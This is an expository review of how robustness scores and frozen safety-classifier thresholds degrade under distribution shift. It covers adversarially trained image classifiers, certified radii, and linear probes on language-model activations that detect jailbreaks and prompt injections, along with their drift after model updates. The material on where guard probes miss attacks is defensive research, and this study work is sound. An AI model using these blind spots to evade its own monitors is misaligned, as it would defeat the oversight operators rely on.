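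A weighted average assumes that the mix of inputs doesn't depend on the model's mistakes, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails. If he notices that the model fails more often on group B's messages, he can imitate them and raise his success rate from 2.9% to 20%. If the model fails on the same messages every time, he needs to find only one and repeat it. The operator can't know the weights beforehand because the attacker's choices determine them.

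Tests of image classifiers deal with part of this problem by measuring robust accuracy. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right label $y$ for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$:

$$A = \sum_x p(x)\,\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

The score assumes the worst-case perturbation for each image, then averages over images. It can stop being valid if the images change or if the attacker uses perturbations outside the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run a strong attack. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

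### Robust accuracy on new data

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much robust accuracy changes when the images or the attack differ from those used in training. They ran about 60,700 evaluations of 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They took 187 models from published work and trained the other 519 themselves.

The benchmark includes 23 changes to the input data. Eight are new sets of images, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Some contain new photographs collected the same way as the originals, while others contain artistic renditions or objects seen from unusual viewpoints. The other 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The researchers computed new perturbations for every model on every new set of images, so the scores measure direct attacks, not transfer. In six further tests, they kept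 the original images and changed the attack.

The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the researchers' estimate of how high robust accuracy on changed data could go if a model scored 100% on the original data.

| Training set and budget | Loss, new data | Loss, new attacks | Predicted ceiling, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by at most 8 | 18 | 18 | 66% |
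| CIFAR-10, total length at most 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% |
| ImageNet, each pixel by at most 4 | 27 | 22 | 43% |

Some changes caused much larger drops than the average. For the models in the first row, the drop was 38 points for artistic renditions, 32 for contrast changes and 30 for fog.

Li and colleagues also report that models with higher original scores lose more, which is true in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model in their main table fell 26 points on new data, from 70.7% to 44.4%, while the weakest fell 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the best model lost a slightly smaller share of its original score (37%, compared with 42%).

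For most changes of data, the models' old and new scores lay close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for) above 0.9. A line through the two CIFAR-10 models above has a slope of 0.70, so 10 extra points on the original data go with 7 extra on the new data. At an original score of 100%, this line gives a new score of 65%, almost the same as the 66% that the researchers predicted from all their models. These ceilings are rough guesses, because no CIFAR-10 model with the pixel budget of 8 had an original score much above 70%, and the line may bend beyond that.

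A line like this preserves the ranking of the models but not their scores. With a pass mark of 50% robust accuracy, 19 of the 20 models in the main CIFAR-10 table would pass on the original images and none would on the changed ones. People can often rely on the old test to tell which of two models is more robust, but not to check that robust accuracy stays above a fixed level, unless somebody has measured the line for that particular change. Measuring it takes labelled images from the new distribution, or an indirect estimate from how often models agree with each other. The slope also varies a lot between changes. For fog on ImageNet it was only about 0.1, so a model that gained 10 points on clear images would gain about 1 point in fog.

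Ordinary accuracy behaves in a similar way. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set built by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. According to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), accuracy is roughly 11–14% lower on it than on the original across many architectures, while the ranking of models stays stable. Miller and colleagues rescaled the accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, then fitted a line to 219 models on the two test sets and got an $R^2$ of 0.996.

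### Training on several domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, which came out a year before the benchmark. They report that robustness generalizes to domains the model has never seen. They trained classifiers on several domains, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on a held-back domain, such as photographs. They used AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attack methods, and limited the change to each pixel to at most 2 levels.

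The table gives results for classifiers whose training included perturbed images. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. TerraIncognita contains images from wildlife cameras in different places, and Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from different hospitals.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, training domains (%) | Ordinary accuracy, new domain (%) | Robust accuracy, training domains (%) | Robust accuracy, new domain (%) |
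|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

Robust accuracy falls by an average of 24 points across the five, about as much as in OODRobustBench. The studies reach different conclusions because they compare these scores with different baselines. Alhamoud and colleagues compare them with the scores of ordinarily trained classifiers, which had a robust accuracy below 0.4% on every new domain, so 56.7% on PACS is a large improvement. Li and colleagues compare each model's new score with its old one, and by that standard the same result is a loss of 19 points. A developer deciding whether adversarial training is worthwhile needs the comparison with ordinary training, but anyone who relies on a frozen score needs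 the comparison with the old score, which shows large losses in both studies.

Most models in OODRobustBench were trained on a single dataset and tested with perturbations of up to 4 or 8 levels per pixel. Alhamoud's classifiers were trained on several domains and tested with smaller perturbations. Both differences should have made the task easier, yet the classifiers' robustness fell at least as much, possibly because the new domains were more distant. The studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much training on several domains helps.

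Alhamoud and colleagues found that two methods of adversarial training ranked the same on new domains as on the training domains. TRADES, the second method, had higher robust accuracy on both in all five datasets. Its lead was often smaller on the new domain. On PACS, it fell from 3.9 points to 1.3.

Robust accuracy can fall because the classifier gets more unaltered images wrong or because attacks succeed more often on those it gets right. On the training domains of PACS, 82% of the correctly classified images withstood the attack. If that share had stayed the same on the new domain, robust accuracy would have been 61.6%, so errors on unaltered images account for about 14 of the 19 points lost. On the hospital data, most of the loss came from attacks succeeding more often. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 4 points, to 91.4%, but the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack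 fell from 87% to 67%. A hospital that monitored only ordinary accuracy would have no reason to suspect that robust accuracy had fallen by 22 points.

CARD-Deck is a method that led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images. On OODRobustBench's changed data, it kept 83.5% ordinary accuracy but had 0.5% robust accuracy.

### When the line breaks down

Gaussian noise produced the largest exception in OODRobustBench. It lowered robust accuracy by 9 points on average, but one model, trained with a published method called HAT, dropped 46 points, from 60.9% to about 15%. Three other models trained with HAT didn't have the problem, including one that used the same sort of extra synthetic data with a smaller network. An evaluator therefore couldn't have predicted the drop from the model's original score or from knowing that it was trained with HAT. The researchers found similar but milder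 drops in models trained with certain kinds of data augmentation, and they don't know the cause.

How well the line fits also depends on which models are included. When the researchers removed weaker models from the CIFAR-10 fits, the line fitted less well for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions. The researchers had trained most of the weaker models themselves with a few similar methods, while the published models were better and more varied. A company is more likely to choose among the better models, for which the line is a less reliable guide to robustness under these changes.

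Even when no one attacks a model, its accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images among ordinarily trained models, though the relation was fairly strong among the adversarially trained models in OODRobustBench ($R^2$ of 0.84). Miller and colleagues also trained many classifiers on the Camelyon17 tissue samples. Among those with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Alhamoud's classifier had a similar score on familiar hospitals and reached 91.4% on a new one, near the top of this range, but its earlier score didn't guarantee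 this.

A strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can hide a large group of cases for which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied 1,800 classifiers that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. On 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new X-rays on which this was not true, and found one with 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. Choosing the classifier with the highest accuracy on familiar data would have meant choosing a worse one for this subset. Accuracy on the other 23% must have risen steeply enough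 with accuracy on familiar data to make the overall correlation positive.

This result is less alarming for a typical hospital than it looks, because the method searches for the subset with the lowest possible correlation. Random subsets of the same data kept a strong positive correlation. But the pattern also held for classifiers that weren't used in the search, so it is not an accident of particular models. The subsets weren't arbitrary either, since classifiers that were better overall did worse on, for example, patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A clinic that treats many such patients could have a mix of inputs close to the bad subset. Similar subsets exist in text. In a set of 52,823 online comments that classifiers had to label as toxic or harmless, about half formed a subset with a correlation of around −0.3. In PACS, the largest such subset was only 6% of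 the images.

A slightly stronger version of a familiar change can also alter how training algorithms rank. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. They trained small networks with more than 20 algorithms, on clean digits and the lowest level of noise, and picked each algorithm's best models at level 4. At that level, the algorithms CAD and Mixup scored 94.1% and 93.2%, but at level 5 they scored 78.7% and 84.1%. With a larger network, ordinary training and an algorithm called spectral decoupling scored 97.4% and 97.8% at level 4, so an evaluation that stopped there would have missed the gap at level 6, where they scored 54.8% and 76.5%. *CNS-Bench* (2025) extends this kind of test to more than 40 ImageNet classifiers, with gradually increasing amounts of snow and other disturbances.

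### Changing the attack

The attack can also change while the images stay the same. In OODRobustBench, a model's score against one attack predicted its score against a similar one fairly well, with $R^2$ always above 0.7 when the new attack used a larger budget or measured the size of the perturbation in another way. The original score also predicted robustness to attacks that shift an image's colours well. But for the CIFAR-10 models trained with a cap of 8, it had almost no predictive value for two other attacks, one that bends the image slightly and one that limits how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network. $R^2$ was close to zero for both.

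The models' ranking changed as well as their scores. A model trained with hypersphere embedding rose from 70th to 3rd overall. Its robust accuracy against the original attack was 53.8%, compared with 70.7% for the best model. Averaged over the six new attacks, it scored 46.2%, while that model scored 35.8%.

Developers can train a model against more kinds of attack, but this usually involves a trade-off. One defence that did this had an average robust accuracy of 47.8% against the six new attacks, compared with 27.9% for standard adversarial training. Against the original attack, it scored 29.4%, compared with 49.4% for standard adversarial training. The two models also had different architectures, which may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues point out that such defences have often been trained on some of the supposedly new attacks, which raises their scores.

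In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) used the 2014 formula behind the panda example, a much weaker attack than AutoAttack, but slightly transformed the perturbation before adding it to the image. Models that withstood the ordinary formula, including some that researchers consider robust to AutoAttack, were vulnerable to this version.

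Whether the old scores were wrong depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. If it fits the original budget, the old robust accuracy was already too high, because the strong attack missed perturbations it should have found. If it exceeds the budget, the old score may have been correct, but it covered a narrower set of attacks than people assumed. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences may generalize poorly beyond the attacks their designers had in mind, and that narrow tests can inflate robustness scores.

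### What a certificate guarantees on a new input

A certificate avoids the problem of untried attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's prediction. Randomized smoothing, the method that Alhamoud and colleagues used, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and has a classifier label each copy. The prediction is the most common label. If the classifier gives that label to a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$, the prediction is constant within a radius of

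$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.32. With a closer vote of 0.6 to 0.4, the radius shrinks to 0.06. The researchers estimated the shares from a sample of 100,000 noisy copies, so the certificate can be wrong. They set the chance of this at 0.1%.

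The proof doesn't depend on where the image came from, so an operator can compute a certificate for an X-ray from a new hospital as easily as for one from the test set, and doesn't need a label to do so. The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

A robustness certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If the classifier consistently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making that mistake when someone alters the image slightly. The certified radius may also be very small. It limits the total length of the perturbation, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over all the values changes each by about a fifth of one level out of 255. That change is a tenth of the cap in Alhamoud's other experiments.

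Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. Unlike a certificate for one image, it depends on which images are tested, so it can change with the input distribution. On PACS, the average certified radius against pixel changes was only about 6% smaller on the new domain than on the training domains. On the hospital data, the drop in certified accuracy was four times as large as on PACS.

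Visual difference between the training images and the new ones was a poor predictor of how much robustness scores dropped. Alhamoud and colleagues measured this difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of the features a neural network computes from two sets of images. Of the four PACS domains, photographs were the furthest from the other three by this measure. Yet when photographs were the new domain, the average certified radius against shifts in position was slightly larger than on the training domains. Four domains are too few to rule out a weak relation, but the success of transferred attacks on comics, food and flowers didn't follow those datasets' visual similarity to ImageNet either.

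A certificate covers only the type of change it was computed for. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than the certified radius, so Alhamoud and colleagues needed a separate method to certify rotation, scaling and other deformations. The amount of change also matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to certify a classifier against shear, which slants the image, on 100 test images that the classifier had labelled correctly. With a limit of 0.1 on the shear, the procedure certified 76 images within 20 minutes each. With a limit of 0.2, it certified 4. Some of the other 96 may still have been safe, since running out of time doesn't prove that an attack exists, but the result at 0.2 could not have been predicted from the 76% score at 0.1.

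## Safety classifiers with fixed weights and thresholds

A guard classifier often stays in service with the same weights and threshold while users send new kinds of messages and the supplier replaces the language model the guard monitors. Its false-positive and true-positive rates can still change a great deal.

### A guard built from a model's activations

Some guards are language models in their own right and read each message separately. A linear probe costs much less because it uses activations, the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it reads the message. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, built their probes in four steps:

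1. Choose a layer of the model and average its activations over the tokens of the message. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this typically gives about 4,000 numbers, which are the probe's features.
2. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Fit a logistic regression to 3,200 training prompts, about half of them harmful. This gives each feature a weight.
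4. Score a separate set of benign prompts, and set the threshold at the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reach.

With $z(x)$ for the standardised features of a message $x$, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the score is

$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

and the guard flags the message if $s(x)$ is at least the threshold $T$.

The last step uses only benign prompts, so the operator chooses the false-positive rate, while the true-positive rate depends on how far harmful prompts score above benign ones. For the base version of Mistral 7B, a probe with an AUROC of 0.917 caught only 39.6% of harmful prompts at the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. On another dataset, a probe for the same model with an AUROC of 0.970 caught 71.3%.

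A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate is also imprecise from the start. With 1,000 benign prompts, it is roughly the tenth-highest score, so a handful of unusual prompts can move it. Chance alone could put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. To keep this chance variation out of their results, Shire and Kim split their benign prompts into calibration and test sets in 1,000 different ways and averaged the results.

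### Threshold drift and ranking collapse

Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. A 1% threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. The table compares this guard with three later situations in which the threshold is unchanged.

| Situation | Benign mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | False positives | Harmful messages caught |
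|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 15% | 83% |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.01% | 5% |
| Harmful scores fall by 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1% | 2% |

When all the scores rise by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the benign mean, and about 15% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. AUROC stays at 0.92 because the ranking doesn't change. Raising the threshold by 1.3 fully corrects this threshold drift.

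A fall in scores is harder to notice than a rise. When all the scores fall by 1.3, the guard misses 95% of harmful messages, but staff may think it has improved because they have fewer false alarms to review.

In the last row, harmful messages barely score higher than benign ones. This is ranking collapse, and changing the threshold cannot fix it. A threshold low enough to flag 5% of benign messages would catch only 7% of harmful ones. At the fixed threshold, the false-positive rate is still 1%, so an operator who monitors only false alarms would not notice the problem.

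### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the model fixed. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or another document that the model processes. A probe read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message.

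The usual test, cross-validation, divides all the prompts into five parts at random, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, so every source in the test also appears in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 rounds.

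| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probability that a benign prompt outranks a malicious one rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that would benefit commercially from showing that existing guards are inadequate, but this result lowers the score of Fomin's own probe. The figures in the right-hand column may even be too high, because Fomin chose the layer for each model by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

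Part of the drop could be threshold drift, though. The 0.912 figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own held-out dataset well. The six datasets with both malicious and benign prompts allow a cleaner test because each has its own AUROC. These ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, code and tables, so the ranking did become much worse there.

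The threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms also varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for jayavibhav, a dataset of jailbreaks and injections. At the default of 0.5, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one benign dataset, Dolly, and 17.4% of the emails in another, Enron. A company that had set its threshold using instructions would not expect so many false alarms on email. Importance weighting couldn't have predicted the false alarm rate on email from a test without emails.

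The type of attack also did not predict whether the probe would detect it. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results on a single dataset also varied by model. InjecAgent hides injections in the output of software tools. Probes caught 98.9% of these injections when applied to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and none when applied to Qwen 3.5 2B's.

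AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at strict thresholds. With a false-positive rate of 4.4% on benign datasets, the Llama probe detected 94.5% of the InjecAgent attacks and 63.4% of the attempts to extract a password. When Fomin tightened the threshold to reduce the false-positive rate to 0.4%, the detection rates fell to 24.3% and 11.5%.

### How a probe learns the dataset

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. For example, a probe can learn that text laid out like an Enron email is safe without learning anything about attacks. This raises its cross-validation score because the test data contains other Enron emails.

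The activations contain enough information for such shortcuts. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, a task where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time with raw activations and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once.

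To find individual shortcuts, Fomin compared each sparse feature's weight in the full probe, $w_j$, with its weight after removing dataset $i$ from training, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The retention of a feature is the worst case over all the datasets:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.06 when the probe is trained without one dataset, its retention is 3%, and nearly all of its weight depends on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 50% and were counted as shortcuts. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, with 7 shortcuts at 30% and 28 at 70%.

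Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests. The single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap either, because it still averaged 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% malicious.

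### Why the standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. The table gives the change in average accuracy on held-out datasets, in percentage points. All the tests used Llama 3.1 8B except the last, which used Gemma 3 27B.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
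| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The best clue to why the gap persisted comes from removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The dataset directions also contained 9.2% of the probe's weight (by squared length), compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that reveals where a prompt came from therefore also indicates whether it is an attack, so removing the dataset information also removes some of the information about attacks.

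The data limit what any of these methods can do. If all the password attacks come from one dataset that contains nothing else, the labels can't distinguish features of password attacks from features of that dataset. Fomin's tuning wasn't exhaustive, so better settings may exist, but new benign and malicious examples in the same format would address the problem more directly.

A probe's score on a held-out dataset depends on which other datasets remain in its training data. When Fomin removed the whole category of harmful requests, rather than only AdvBench or only HarmBench, accuracy on those two datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on each had helped the probe recognise the other. Accuracy could therefore drop more than the leave-one-dataset-out scores suggest if a company's customers send something unlike any of the 17 datasets.

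### A new model under an old probe

Shire and Kim kept the prompts the same and changed the model. They trained a probe on one version of an open model, set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, and then applied both to the activations of the next version. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 combinations of update and dataset (cells). All the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

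A cell counted as a failure if the false-positive rate at least doubled, meaning the guard "fails closed" and blocks more legitimate messages, or fell by at least half, meaning it "fails open" and lets more through. The table shows seven of the 18 cells. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions.

| Update | False positives, new rate ÷ old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before → after (%) | AUROC, before → after |
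|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71.0 → 89.8 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, next training step | 1.1 | 82.9 → 83.7 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
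| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the Mistral update in the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these averages because it is the average of the ratios from many random splits.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed more. These figures are close to those of the normal distribution in which all scores rose by 1.3.

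An operator who monitored AUROC would have missed every failure. Shire and Kim applied the criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which counts a probe as stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70. None of the 18 cells met either criterion.

Loosening the threshold from 1% to 5% false positives reduced the number of failed cells from 11 to six, but it seems to have helped less than that drop suggests. The five cells that no longer failed had moved from just above the cutoff to just below it, with ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% threshold and 1.6 to 1.8 at the 5% threshold. The highest ratio at the 5% threshold was still 5.2, so the guard flagged about a quarter of benign prompts.

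### Two phases that don't compare

In the study's first phase, 8 of 9 cells failed, all of them closed. In the second, 3 of 9 failed, two closed and one open. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a base model into an instruct model, while most of those in the second did not. This might suggest that such updates are more dangerous for a guard than updates to an existing instruct model.

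In the first phase, Shire and Kim also gave every model plain text, even the instruct models, which normally receive messages in a chat format with special markers. In the second, they used the chat format for the instruct models and averaged activations only over the user's message. The second phase also used only one of the two datasets, with a larger number of benign prompts for calibration. They chose the second phase's updates by a rule written before they saw any of its results, but no written rule explains the choice of updates in the first phase.

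When Shire and Kim took the probe's activations at the last position of the formatted text instead of averaging, three cells in the second phase changed category. One went from failing closed to failing open, one stopped failing, and one that hadn't failed now failed open. The test also chose a new layer for each probe, so the reading position may not be the only cause. With so many differences, the gap between 8 of 9 and 3 of 9 isn't evidence about the type of update. The single cell that failed open is also too little evidence to estimate how often updates weaken a guard.

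### Why the scores move

When an update shifts the model's activations, the probe's score changes only to the extent that the shift is along the probe's weight vector. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained Mistral 7B further on either general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the average activation of benign prompts had moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction in both cases, with a cosine of about −0.001 for the general training and 0.041 for the safety training. A random direction in a representation this wide would typically give about 0.012.

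But the movement was long, at 29 and 51 standard deviations. Multiplying each length by the cosine of its angle to the probe's direction gives a shift along that direction of about −0.04 for the general training and +2.1 for the safety training. At the worst layer, false positives rose to 1.6 times the target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. Safety training may therefore move benign prompts towards what an old probe classifies as harmful. Shire and Kim present this as an interpretation, since each result comes from a single training run.

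The shift in scores is rarely uniform. To measure how much the spread matters, the researchers adjusted the old scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then calculated the false-positive rate that would result. In the second phase, this estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate in 90.5% of 63 tests at different layers, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. Many of the real rates had barely changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% with both adjustments and 41% with only the mean.

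### Checking and re-setting the threshold

An operator can detect threshold drift without labelling any new messages by keeping the benign prompts that set the threshold and scoring them again after an update. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of their old scores, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those of their new scores. If both sets are roughly normal, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of about

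$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{1-\Phi\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, $T$ is 2.33 and the mean rises from 0 to 1.3, so $G$ is about 15.

Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. It flagged 91.8% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 93.6% and clearing 88.6%, so an operator gains little from assuming a normal distribution. A general test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of the failures but also flagged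 almost half of the harmless cases.

About two-thirds of these 156 combinations were failures. If only one update in ten damaged the guard, about half of the check's alarms would be false at the same error rates. That would be tolerable because an alarm only prompts the operator to set the threshold again.

Re-setting moves the threshold to the value that 1% of the stored benign prompts reach under their new scores, and leaves the probe's weights unchanged. In all nine cells of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With 1,000 stored prompts, it takes a single pass through the updated model. Both the check and the re-set depend on the update and the stored reference prompts being trustworthy.

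Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After the worst Mistral update, the guard caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. With the threshold reset to give 1% false positives, it caught 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. On the other dataset, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. AUROC had fallen by less than 0.006 on both, so detection at a strict threshold can drop noticeably even when AUROC barely changes. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

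The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on old instructions may give a much higher rate on emails, as Fomin's results for Dolly and Enron suggest. Resetting the threshold can correct for a new model, but not for a kind of message missing from the stored prompts.

Shire and Kim also tried a more elaborate repair, which maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's before applying the probe. It preserved AUROC, but one version of the mapping left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells of each phase. Another version did better but still missed in 6 of 9 cells in one phase and 4 of 9 in the other. A developer who judged the repair by AUROC would have approved it even though the threshold was still wrong.

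### When no threshold works

Safety probes for images and text gave a very different result. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, to recognise requests that are harmful only in context, such as asking how to serve a dish that the photograph shows to be spoiled. They trained each probe on one of two benchmarks, VSCBench or MSSBench, set its threshold for 5% false positives there, and tested it on the other. There were 16 tests, covering four layers per model and both directions.

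The old threshold was unreliable. Probes from VSCBench had false-positive rates of 2% to 14% on MSSBench, while those from MSSBench had rates of 55% to 79% on VSCBench. This resembles the failures that Shire and Kim found. Zhang and colleagues then reset the threshold using benign examples from the new benchmark, which brought false-positive rates to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 tests. This result was almost guaranteed because they used the same examples to set the threshold and to measure the rate.

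Yet the guards now detected only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful inputs, averaged over the four layers, depending on the model and direction. A guard that flagged 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% of the harmful ones. When the researchers used the test labels to choose the best threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, detection rose only to between 6.9% and 14.8%, because the guards' scores separated harmful from benign inputs poorly. AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, and in tests where they fell below 0.5, harmful inputs tended to score slightly lower than benign ones.

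The paper compares these detection rates with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmark, but this comparison exaggerates the loss from transfer. The higher figures come from a split in which many test photographs also appeared in training, including those for 58.5% of MSSBench's records. When Zhang and colleagues kept the training and test photographs separate, probes trained and tested on the same benchmark had detection rates of 30% to 41%, still much higher than those of the transferred probes.

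Shortcuts are a likely cause. These probes read a part of the model that processes the image without access to the request, so they couldn't combine the two. They could still score well on MSSBench because each photograph keeps the same label whatever the user asks. Learning which kinds of photograph one benchmark labels as dangerous probably wouldn't help a probe rank another benchmark's inputs correctly. The researchers didn't isolate the shortcut's effect on transfer, so they leave the cause unresolved.

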